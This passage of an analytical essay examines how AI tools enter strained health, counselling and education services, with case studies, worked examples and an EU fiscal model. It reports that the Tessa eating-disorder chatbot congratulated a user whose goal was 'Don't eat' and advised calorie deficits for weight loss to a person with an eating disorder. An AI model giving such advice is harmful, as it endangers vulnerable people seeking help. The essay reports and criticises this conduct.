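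Industry groups also mix concerns about shortages with economic ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter to the FDA, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access, discourage investment or cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI. The letter mentions underserved communities, but its concerns about investment and the U.S. lead would be just as pressing if every patient had a doctor.

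### Standards that did not fall

Several authorities have kept or tightened their standards while shortages continued. In 2025 Texas passed a law to phase out uncertified teachers in core subjects, and Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy although both are short of counsellors. A shortage can even lead to stricter rules once enough people have seen what the stopgap is like.

At the FDA, too, the formal standard has stayed high. An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none that used generative AI. Moen, whose company makes a wellness app, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The agency has continued to clear more conventional software for psychiatric patients through its normal process. In an August 2026 discussion paper, however, it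 raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

The FDA is less cautious than the empty list suggests, however. Medicare patients can already use Unpacked, which is not on the list. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes TEMPO as in effect a new route to market that moves evidence collection to after the launch. A regulator can leave its standard for authorisation unchanged and still let a product reach patients who need help by not enforcing that standard.

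## How do standards slip inside clinics, schools and helplines?

A service can become less safe even if no regulator changes a rule. Managers may use a tool to replace the staff it was bought to help, or give each supervisor more cases than one person can check. More slowly, staff may lose skills they no longer use, and governments may train fewer people because they expect AI to do the work. The best documented of these changes is the replacement of staff, especially at an American helpline in 2023.

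### The eating disorders helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with 90 to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from an eating disorder. After the pandemic began, contacts more than doubled, and many more callers were suicidal or reported abuse. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46 per cent of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days.

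In the summer of 2022, helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) petitioned managers for adequate staffing, ongoing training and opportunities for promotion. They did not ask for more money, according to *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (Labor Notes, 2023) by Abbie Harper, who worked there. They voted for a union on 17 March 2023 and formally notified NEDA of the certified result on 27 March. Four days later, NEDA told them it would close the helpline and move to a chatbot called Tessa.

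NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the decision. Its managers said that volunteers without crisis training could not take responsibility for calls from people in crisis, and that duties to report self-harm and child abuse were driving up its insurance premiums. They wanted those callers to contact 988, the national crisis line, instead.

Researchers had designed Tessa for a different group of people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a scripted course of eight sessions for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers excluded anyone who already seemed to have one from their trial and told them where to find help, including at the helpline that NEDA was now closing.

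Even the scripted version of Tessa made mistakes. When it asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them. It gave much worse advice in late May 2023, when it told Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. NEDA at first dismissed her claims, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. The shutdown left people who needed help without either the helpline or the chatbot.

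Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added generative AI in 2022 so the chatbot could write its own replies. Its chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it. The published trial had tested the scripted Tessa, so it was no longer good evidence about the product people were using. NEDA also received a warning in October 2022, five months before it announced the closure, when the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa was telling users to avoid "unhealthy" snacks.

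### What the case shows about cost pressure

Demand for NEDA's helpline had doubled, but NEDA had not hired enough people to meet it, and callers were waiting a week or more. Managers used that wait as an argument for closing the service, although more staff would have shortened it. Reporting duties meant to protect callers also made the human service more expensive to insure, which made a chatbot easier to justify.

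The link to cost disease is much weaker, because volunteers did most of the work and the paid staff weren't asking for higher wages. The immediate cause was a sudden rise in demand, which could have overwhelmed the helpline even if its costs had stayed constant for decades.

The case doesn't show whether NEDA acted because of the queue, the liability or the union. NEDA announced the closure four days after the union's notice, which is suspicious, but a board may discuss a closure for months beforehand. The staff complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) of retaliation. NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) lists a charge filed in April as withdrawn on 31 May, and a second NLRB page lists the same withdrawal date for a charge filed in May, which suggests that the NLRB never ruled on the motive.

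No one knows how many users the advice harmed, either, and Maxwell was testing the chatbot. The diet tips came from the software upgrade, not from the decision to close the helpline. But the closure made the fault more dangerous, because NEDA was directing people with eating disorders to Tessa while removing the staff who might have noticed the problem.

### When the assistant becomes the service

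NEDA made the switch in one decision, but it can also happen gradually. A clinic buys a tool to handle simple cases, does not replace staff who leave, and eventually has too few people for the difficult ones. The evidence that persuaded the clinic to buy the tool may date from when those people were still there.

Therapists say standards are slipping at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system that both insures and treats patients. Teams of licensed clinicians in Northern California handled triage, deciding what care each patient needed and how soon, until 2023, according to therapists quoted by Piedmont Exedra. The National Union of Healthcare Workers' *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators* (2025) alleges that Kaiser replaced them with unlicensed telephone staff, who read scripted questions and use an algorithm to decide when patients should be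 seen. In July 2026 the union filed another complaint, about an online questionnaire for people who think they have anxiety or depression. *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (Ibarra, 2026) reports the union's claim that the software recommends care instantly, with no clinician overseeing it.

In *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026), a triage clinician says her team shrank from nine people to three in just over three years. On a typical day, up to a third of her calls are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care.

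Kaiser told KALW that it "does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians" (*SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser's use of AI*, 2026). The state regulator is investigating. Most of the evidence comes from a union that is negotiating a contract. A multiple-choice questionnaire is much simpler than a chatbot that gives therapy, but it could still send a suicidal patient to the wrong queue because it cannot detect hesitation in someone's voice.

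Kaiser's proposals in contract talks would let it outsource care, exclude therapists from clinical decisions and refer more patients to AI therapy platforms. In KALW's *AI use in mental health care centered in Kaiser contract fight* (2026), a social worker says that when staff asked whether Kaiser planned to replace them, its negotiators said they "wanted that flexibility". About 2,400 mental health professionals went on strike for a day in March 2026, Newsday reports. Four days of mediation in August failed, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands*. However, Kaiser has agreed with a different group of unions to give workers a say in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*.

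Kaiser made $9.3 billion last year, according to KQED, so it is not short of money as NEDA was. But it has a stronger incentive to use AI than an ordinary insurer has, because it employs therapists itself and can cut their jobs.

Ordinary insurers can steer patients too. Brianna Reinhold, who owns three counselling clinics in Arizona, told Truthdig for *AI's Threat to Mental Health Care* that Blue Cross Blue Shield had begun requiring her to conduct the first interview with every new client of her 15 therapists. After an audit, it demanded $298,000 back for care it considered unnecessary. Meanwhile, some of her clients received letters offering three free AI sessions. Her account is one side of a bitter dispute, and the insurer may have sent the letters for unrelated reasons. Even so, the insurer's demands make human therapy harder to provide, while the free sessions make AI easier to try.

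### More cases than a supervisor can check

Companies often answer concerns about AI counselling by promising that a clinician will supervise it. The protection this gives depends on how much time the clinician has for each case.

Suppose a supervisor spends 30 hours a week reading transcripts of AI counselling sessions, and each transcript takes 6 minutes to read properly. Each client has one session a week. One session in 200 contains something dangerous, such as a hint of a suicide plan, and a proper reading catches nine in ten of these. If time runs out, the supervisor leaves the rest unread.

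| Clients per supervisor | Minutes available per session | Sessions left unread each week | Dangerous sessions missed each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 600 | 3 | 300 | 1.65 |
| 1,200 | 1.5 | 900 | 4.65 |

If the supervisor costs 60 an hour, doubling the clients from 300 to 600 saves 3 per session and increases missed dangers elevenfold. The manager can see the saving in the accounts, but nobody has read the sessions that would reveal the harm.

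Software that flags suspicious sessions can help a lot. Suppose it flags 60 of the 1,200 sessions, including four in five of the dangerous ones. The supervisor can read all 60 and still have time for 240 others, which reduces missed dangers from 4.65 to about 1.5 a week. But most clients then depend entirely on the software, which may well miss the same veiled remarks that the chatbot misunderstands.

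The example also optimistically assumes that people stay alert when nearly everything they read is harmless. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching pictures for a particular object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the pictures contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when one in a hundred did. Reading transcripts is a different task, but the supervisor in the example is looking for something even rarer.

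Evidence from real services is patchy. Chan and colleagues gave each reviewer of Tessa's conversations 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month, which took up to two hours, or less than two seconds a line. Reviewers could still find many clumsy replies because they knew the script well, but the same pace would be far too fast for open conversations in which any reply might be new. Call-centre nurses at Kaiser say pressure to keep calls short endangers patients, but they don't find out what happens after a caller hangs up. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026) reports that a 2024 request for public records found no patient complaints about call times. This is weak reassurance, because a caller can't easily tell what a hurried nurse failed to ask.

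Schools had a version of this problem before chatbots. Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues studied a large American school district where pupils who had failed a course could retake it online in a computer room. One teacher often supervised pupils working on many different subjects, so individual help was limited. Younger pupils who took these courses tended to do worse than similar classmates, although older ones earned more of the credits they needed to graduate. A school that judged the programme by its graduation rate could have missed that pupils were learning less.

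### Skills that staff no longer practise

A supervisor also has to be good enough to notice the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The doctors then used it for some patients but not others.

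The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Patients | Share in whom the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

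When working without AI, doctors found adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients than they had before AI was introduced, a relative fall of about a fifth. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. They suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first, and tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.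 The result justifies a controlled study, but it doesn't prove that AI made these doctors worse.

There is no comparable study of counsellors or teachers. A counsellor who reads AI summaries instead of listening to clients might become slower to notice a change in mood, and a teacher who never marks essays might lose track of how pupils think. New staff may be at greater risk than experienced ones, since they might never acquire the skill. If staff get worse, the AI will look better in later comparisons with them even when it hasn't improved.

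### Training fewer people

Radiology, the reading of medical scans, is the standard example of the risk of planning around AI that does not yet exist. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists, expecting deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But American vacancy rates for radiologists reached a record high in 2025, according to IPPR. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall at 32 per cent, or 2,313 full-time consultants. Over five years, demand for complex scans grew by 5.9 per cent a year and the workforce by 3.9 per cent.

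AI has not closed the gap, although three-quarters of British radiology departments now use it. The figures quoted earlier, 6 per cent of clinical directors reporting less work and 37 per cent reporting more, date from 2024. They leave out the 30 per cent who weren't using AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *New evidence emerges on U.K. radiology's workforce crisis*. The 2025 census had a separate question for each type of tool. Among departments using AI to interpret images, 13 per cent reported less work and 15 per cent reported more. The change in the question makes the two years hard to compare, so this may not be an improvement.

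Checking AI's output takes up much of the time that AI might save. One British radiologist said in the census that AI slows the reading of stroke scans because doctors who disagree with it have to explain why in the report. An American radiologist who considers himself an AI optimist said in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) that he has to make more decisions every day because of AI. But in cancer treatment, the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 76 per cent of centres using AI to outline tumours before radiotherapy say it reduces their workload. An oncologist still checks each outline but no longer has to draw it from scratch.

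Hinton's forecast about radiology was wrong, but Britain did not follow his advice, so its experience does not show what happens when a country acts on such a forecast. The number of trainee radiologists there has grown by about 5 per cent a year, and there are now 11 applicants for each place, up from about 4 in 2013. Money is the main obstacle to training more. English hospital trusts pay half the cost of each training post, and 38 per cent of radiology departments had a hiring freeze in 2025, twice as many as the year before. Meanwhile, hospitals spent £362 million on outsourcing, overtime and temporary doctors, enough to pay more than 3,000 consultants.

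A simple calculation shows why a halt in radiology training would be hard to reverse. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists, and each year 5 per cent leave and 90 newly trained ones join. Training takes six years. Now suppose the government accepts no trainees for five years.

| End of year | Radiologists if training continues | Radiologists if intake stops in years 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,181 | 1,181 |
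| 8 | 1,269 | 1,094 |
| 11 | 1,345 | 938 |

For the first six years, the decision seems to do no harm, because people already in training keep qualifying. Even if the government realises its mistake at the end of year five, it can't prevent the number of radiologists from falling, because anyone who starts training in year six won't qualify until year twelve. By year eleven the country has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it would have had. It also has fewer people to train the next group, and hospitals may have to accept AI they would otherwise have rejected.

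England is considering a much milder version for its health service as a whole. A 2023 plan aimed to double medical school places and nearly double nurse training places by 2031/32. According to the Health Foundation, the present government has distanced itself from those targets and expects fewer staff in 2035 than the earlier plan did. *NHS to recruit fewer staff but more GPs, leaked plan suggests* (Dean, 2026) describes a draft leaked in May 2026 that relied more on AI while allowing for up to 49,000 more family doctors. The government also hopes to need fewer staff by moving care out of hospitals, so AI only partly explains the lower staffing plans. The King's Fund calls this a valid political choice but says the government must base it on realistic assumptions about productivity. Staff growth in the year to March 2026 was already the lowest in thirteen years, according to the Royal College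 of Nursing.

### Do poorer people get the AI?

If human services keep getting more expensive, richer people may keep seeing a person while everyone else gets software. In counselling, this could happen through insurance. Truthdig reports that a growing number of therapists treat only clients who pay out of pocket. People who depend on insurance have fewer therapists to choose from, and some are being offered free AI sessions. Nobody has measured how many patients have ended up with AI this way.

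Data on AI use by income are mixed. In a late 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 62 per cent of American teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with 52 per cent in poorer households. Character.AI was more popular among the poorer teenagers, 14 per cent of whom used it, compared with 7 per cent of the richer ones. The survey covered all uses, including homework, so it is weak evidence of who relies on a chatbot for support. The link between concern about cost and heavier use of Ash is more relevant, but cost can also deter people on middle incomes, and the Ash study did not compare users by income.

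In British radiology, staff shortages vary greatly by region. London has 22 per cent fewer consultants than it needs, while North East England, a much poorer region, has 43 per cent fewer. Shortages alone don't explain where AI is used. Scotland and Northern Ireland both have a 28 per cent shortfall, but only 38 per cent of Scottish health boards use AI in radiology, while every hospital in Northern Ireland does.

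Some rich families pay extra for AI. Alpha School, an American private school chain, charges $40,000 a year or more at many of its campuses and teaches academic subjects through software for about two hours a day. It also employs adults to motivate the children and run workshops for the rest of the day. The pupils in Heinrich's study, who were more likely than their classmates to come from poor families, also learned from software, but many shared one busy teacher with a whole room.

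## Can more money and more staff relieve the pressure?

In his 2012 book *The Cost Disease*, Baumol argued that rich countries can always afford these services because productivity growth makes most other things cheaper. He saw "no need to contemplate reductions" in health care or education, as quoted in *The Cost Disease*, The Incidental Economist's series of blog posts about the book. He projected that between 2005 and 2105 the average American would become eight times richer and health care's share of the US economy would grow from 15 to 62 per cent. The remaining 38 per cent would still buy about 3.6 times as much of everything else as in 2005.

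The usual reply is that taxes would have to rise steeply. Governments pay for roughly half of American health care. If they kept paying that share, their bill would grow from about 7.5 to 31 per cent of the economy. The Incidental Economist lists this among the worries that remain even if Baumol is right, along with the chance that productivity growth slows or that its benefits go mostly to the rich.

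But some of the increase would come from choosing to buy more care. In the projection, health spending per person grows 33-fold. If doctors' and nurses' pay rose in line with the economy, an hour of their time would cost eight times as much, so Americans would also be buying about four times as much care. In Baumol's model, a government can keep the old level of service without raising tax rates, as the earlier counselling example showed.

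*Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state* (Andersen and Kreiner, 2016) shows that, under Baumol's own assumptions, a government can adjust income taxes to maintain public services and leave no household worse off, although average tax rates rise at every income level. The government therefore avoids what Andersen and Kreiner describe as a trilemma, the common fear that it must accept more harmful taxes, cut services or redistribute less. But their model has no capital, so it doesn't account for the possibility that, as AI does more of the work, income may shift from wages, which governments tax heavily, to the owners of machines and software.

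### What automation does to public budgets

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, by four economists in Uppsala, estimates how much this shift would matter in the European Union. Its starting point is an identity for the government's deficit before interest payments, as a share of value added (the total of wages and capital income). Let S be the share that goes on public services and L the share paid as wages. With average EU tax rates for 2023, the identity is:

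Deficit = S − 0.370L − 0.196(1 − L) − 0.196(1 − S) − other items

The three middle terms are taxes on wages, on capital income and on private consumption. "Other items" covers all other taxes, minus cash benefits and other spending, and the model holds it constant as a share of value added. Each percentage point of income that moves from wages to capital therefore adds 0.174 points to the deficit, and each extra point spent on public services adds 1.196.

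The result depends on how governments respond to growth, so the model has two rules. Under the first, people get the amount of public services they would choose if they paid the full cost themselves. Under the second, the government freezes the quantity of services. At the start, machines do about 54 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 22 per cent in public services, which include administration and defence as well as health, education and social work. In the benchmark, those shares rise by 5 and 2.5 percentage points, and each newly automated task at first costs 20 per cent less than before.

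If services follow demand, output then grows by about 12 per cent and the deficit rises by 0.87 points. If the government freezes services, the deficit falls by 1.54 points, because spending on them shrinks relative to a larger economy. The 0.87-point rise is about two-thirds as large as the increase in age-related public spending that the European Commission expects between 2022 and 2070.

Cost disease accounts for less than 0.1 points of the rise. Almost all the rest comes from the shrinking share of income that goes to wages. In Baumol's model, pay keeps up with productivity in the goods sector. Here, wages rise by only 2.8 per cent while capital income grows by 23 per cent, so public services become 1.5 per cent more expensive. Growth of this kind would be much less likely than past growth to make an hour of care more expensive, but it would also bring in less tax relative to its size.

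A government might hope to relieve the pressure by automating its own services faster. The table shows the results if the private sector automates 5 per cent of its tasks and the public sector automates none, half that share or the same share.

| Further tasks automated in public services | Output growth | Deficit from spending | Deficit from lost tax share | Total, services follow demand | Total, services frozen |
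|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | +0.12 | +0.70 | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| 2.5 points (benchmark) | 12.3% | +0.09 | +0.79 | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| 5 points | 13.5% | +0.05 | +0.87 | +0.92 | −1.78 |

(Output growth is for services that follow demand, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.) Faster public automation makes each service cheaper. But wages in the model depend only on automation in the private sector, so all the additional income goes to capital, which governments tax at about half the rate of wages. People also want more public services as the economy grows, which uses up most of the saving. The difference between the rows is small enough that other assumptions could reverse it. If automating a task saved 30 per cent instead of 20, public automation would reduce the rise in the deficit in seven of the 27 countries.

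By contrast, AI that helps public staff do more reduces the deficit under both rules. If a teacher prepares lessons faster or a doctor reaches a diagnosis sooner, the service becomes cheaper and no income moves from wages to capital. When services follow demand, however, the deficit falls only if AI raises productivity by a larger percentage in public services than in the private sector, because a larger gain in private firms brings back ordinary cost disease.

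### How far to trust the model

The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and some of the assumptions matter more than the choice of scenario. The model has only one kind of worker and assumes that everyone who wants a job has one. If automation put people out of work, governments would collect less tax and pay more in benefits. The benchmark also assumes that Europeans own the new machines. If foreign investors financed all of them and paid no European tax on the income, the deficit would rise by 2.9 points under either rule. That case is plausible for AI, since many leading AI companies are American.

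Cash benefits could reverse the result. The benchmark assumes they grow as fast as the economy. If pensions and other benefits rose only with wages, their share of value added would fall by about 1.5 percentage points. That would more than cover the deficit, but pensioners would then be paying for everyone else's care and teaching.

Governments could also change taxes. In Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where the gap between taxes on labour and capital is about 7 points, the deficit rises by roughly half the EU figure or less. By the identity above, raising the EU's tax rate on capital income from 19.6 to about 21.3 per cent would cover the whole 0.87 points, as long as it didn't drive investment away. So the model shows that growth won't automatically fund Europe's services, but not that Europe will be unable to pay for them.

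It also suggests how AI-driven growth could create shortages. In the benchmark, a government that doesn't let the deficit rise or change taxes and benefit rules can expand public services by 7.3 per cent, while demand grows by 11.3 per cent. The government would then provide almost 4 per cent less than people want, or about 10 per cent less if it froze services.

### Higher pay and higher fees

A larger budget shortens a queue only if it pays for more hours of service. The main ways of adding hours differ greatly in speed and cost.

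| Measure | Time before it adds much | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Months, mainly because fewer people leave | Goes to all staff, including those who would have stayed |
| Higher insurer fees | Months | Applies to existing appointments as well as new ones |
| More training places | One year for some therapists, eight or more for an American psychiatrist | Training, then salaries |
| Immigration | Months | Recruitment, and enforcement against abusive employers |
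| Wider licences | Months after the law changes | Possibly worse care in difficult cases |
| AI for paperwork | Weeks | Subscriptions, and time spent checking for errors |

Pay affects whether staff stay. England gave some early-career maths and physics teachers payments worth about 8 per cent of their salary. Sam Sims and Asma Benhenda found in a 2022 study that eligible teachers were 23 per cent less likely to leave state schools. Keeping a teacher this way cost 32 per cent less than training a replacement.

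Holding pay down can lead to more deaths. Carol Propper and John Van Reenen studied English hospitals, where nurses earned nearly the same everywhere although other local wages varied. In their 2010 paper, a 10 per cent increase in outside wages was associated with a 7 per cent rise in deaths among patients admitted with heart attacks. This is close to a direct test of what happens when a public employer resists cost disease by keeping pay low while wages elsewhere rise.

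Krista Ruffini of Georgetown University examined American nursing homes in places that raised the minimum wage. Low-paid staff stayed longer, inspectors found fewer violations, and fewer residents died. Homes protected their profits by attracting residents who could pay more and raising their fees. Higher wages therefore improved care but did not necessarily make it available to people who rely on public funding.

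Fee increases are expensive because they apply to every appointment. In the earlier example, the insurer had to raise its fee from $100 to $122 to get 1,000 sessions a week instead of 820. Clients pay $20 of each fee, so the insurer's weekly bill rises from $65,600 to $102,000. That comes to about $202 for each extra session, compared with $5 for an AI session in the same example.

The real response may be weaker than in the example. In 2013 and 2014 the US government raised the fees that Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for primary care. Daniel Polsky and colleagues had callers pose as new patients in ten states. The share of Medicaid callers who could get an appointment rose from 58.7 to 66.4 per cent, or about 1.25 percentage points for each 10 per cent increase in fees. Doctors knew the increase was temporary and might have responded more to a permanent one.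 Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell, who used a wider range of fee changes, estimated that paying doctors as much for Medicaid patients as for privately insured ones would close more than two-thirds of the gap in access for adults and all of it for children. Both studies concern doctors' appointments. Therapists who already fill their diaries with private clients may respond differently.

### Training, immigration and wider licences

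Training can be quicker than the long wait for a psychiatrist suggests. When England launched its talking-therapy service in 2008, it planned to train 3,600 therapists in three years, many of them for a new job that required a one-year course. It roughly met that target, with funding that rose to £173 million a year. More than a million people now start treatment annually, and about half of those who complete a course recover. Some would have recovered anyway, and the service has the waiting problems described earlier. Still, the government expanded counselling on a large scale by paying for it and redesigning the work.

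Immigration can fill posts within months, but a government can cut off that supply faster than training programmes can replace it. In 2022 the UK began to let employers recruit care workers from abroad on a large scale, and in the year to March 2024 about 105,000 people joined England's care workforce that way. Vacancies then fell, as described earlier. But some employers charged recruits illegal fees or had no work for them, and the government revoked more than 470 care companies' licences to sponsor workers. In July 2025 it closed the route to new recruits from overseas.

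Using American data, Kristin Butcher, Kelsey Moran and Tara Watson estimated in 2022 that a rise of 10 percentage points in immigrants' share of the less-educated local workforce reduces the share of over-65s living in institutions by 1.5 points, or about a quarter, presumably because more older people can get help at home.

Recruiting abroad may move the shortage to a poorer country, though evidence from the Philippines is more encouraging. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that when the United States admitted more Filipino nurses, so many people trained in the hope of leaving that nine additional nurses qualified for each one who emigrated. But the share who passed the licensing exam fell, and a country with fewer private nursing colleges might not respond in this way.

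Letting more people do the work can help most where specialists are scarce. Alexander and Schnell studied American states that let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced degrees, prescribe without a doctor's supervision. People reported better mental health afterwards and fewer died by suicide, especially in areas short of psychiatrists. David Chan and Yiqun Chen found worse results in emergency departments for military veterans, where patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed 11 per cent longer and had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions than patients treated by doctors. The two results are compatible because a nurse practitioner in an area with no psychiatrist mostly treats people who would otherwise go without care, whereas one in an emergency department replaces a doctor.

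Some counselling does not require a professional licence. In Zimbabwe, Dixon Chibanda and colleagues trained lay health workers for little more than a week to teach problem-solving to people with depression or anxiety, usually on a bench outside a clinic. In a trial of 573 patients, 14 per cent of those who saw a lay worker had depression six months later, compared with 50 per cent of those who received improved usual care. With supervision and a narrow, well-tested method, these workers did far better than one would expect from Baumol's low opinion of amateurs. AI counsellors should be compared with lay workers like these as well as with a waiting list.

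### AI for paperwork

An AI scribe is note-taking software that listens to an appointment and drafts the record. It could relieve pressure on clinicians without replacing them, but the measured time savings are small.

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026). For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, the 1,809 who got a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation than they otherwise would have. They saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7 per cent, and did about as much work outside office hours as before. At four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who expected to benefit may be overrepresented.

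If productivity elsewhere grows by 2 per cent a year, cost disease would cancel a 1.7 per cent gain in about ten months. In the insurance example, 1.7 per cent more sessions would supply only 14 of the 180 missing sessions. Clinicians who used their scribe in at least half of visits saved 27 minutes and saw one more patient a week, but only 32 per cent used it that often, according to Mass General Brigham, one of the health systems in the study.

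Randomised trials also give modest results. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), by Lukac and colleagues, assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 per cent, while Microsoft's product made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits and said that clinically significant mistakes appeared "occasionally". Another trial, described in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, found a saving of about 22 minutes a day. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated the evidence on time savings as low certainty, and its pooled estimate was compatible with no saving.

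UCSF, a Californian university, reports a larger figure of 5.8 per cent more billed work among its doctors who adopted scribes. But billed work is a poor measure of supply, because a doctor with more detailed notes can sometimes charge more for the same appointment.

Scribes may do more for a shortage by keeping clinicians from quitting. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days. That study had no comparison group, but both randomised trials also found signs of less exhaustion. According to a commentary quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, health systems will squander this benefit if they fill the saved time with more visits. A manager with a long waiting list will be tempted to add those visits, which might shorten the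 queue this year but lead to more resignations later.

Savings look much larger when staff estimate them. Somerset Council in England says social workers who tried a note-taking tool reported saving around 11 hours a week. No trial of scribes found anything close to that. Social workers write very long assessments, so their savings may be greater than doctors', but a council shouldn't plan its staffing on such a figure before anyone has measured the savings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils. It found that councils judge the tools mainly by efficiency and focus less on the people receiving care, as Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*. An error in a child protection record could do serious harm years later.

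The evidence for teachers is better. A randomised trial described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* found that teachers who used ChatGPT with a short guide spent 56.2 minutes a week planning lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others. Experts who didn't know which materials came from ChatGPT saw no loss of quality. The saving is 31 per cent of planning time but less than 1 per cent of a 45-hour week. Paperwork tools are cheap enough to be worth having, and they fit the kind of AI that helps public budgets in the European model, but savings this small can't replace hiring.

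### Rising spending as a source of jobs

Imas sees rising spending on human services as a solution to the loss of jobs to AI, and credits the researcher Saffron Huang with making the same point. In their view, cost disease is "a feature, not a bug" because as machines make goods cheap, people spend more of their income on care, teaching, therapy and hospitality, and workers move into those jobs. Huang imagines a future in which today's luxuries become ordinary and most household spending pays for somebody's time.

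Imas points out that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for education, entertainment and eating out. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas argues that demand for human workers will remain substantial in rich countries, but does not claim that wages will keep their present share of income.

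The economist Adam Ozimek makes a similar case in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Ozimek also notes that the country has more musicians than ever. A reader replied that the population has grown much faster, so it has only about half as many musicians per person as in 1900. The history of music shows that demand for human work can survive automation, but not that it will grow enough to employ everyone machines displace.

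If displaced workers did move into care, they would ease its shortage, but they might move because other jobs had become worse. In the European model, if the amount of capital stays fixed, as it might in the short run, automation reduces wages by 9 to 10 per cent and public services become cheaper to staff.

The argument about jobs also leaves out people who need a service but can't pay for it. The price of counselling follows wages, so in the European benchmark a person who lives on wages can buy about as many hours as before, while one who lives on capital income can buy about 20 per cent more. Until more counsellors qualify, those extra hours have to come from another client, most likely one whose insurer pays a low fixed fee. Spending on counselling and the number of counselling jobs could both rise while that client waits longer and turns to a chatbot.

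One reader of Imas's essay objected that it assumes the gains from AI will reach most of the population, which is doubtful in the United States. Ozimek accepts that redistribution may be necessary and calls it a political challenge more than an economic one. He also proposes a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up low pay. For home carers and nursery staff, this could both raise earnings and lower the price of an hour of care. It would do less for counselling, where pay is higher and the long training limits how many people can take the jobs. The government would also have to fund the subsidy while wages, which it taxes most heavily, became a smaller part of the economy.

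## Which safety rules hold up when people are waiting for help?

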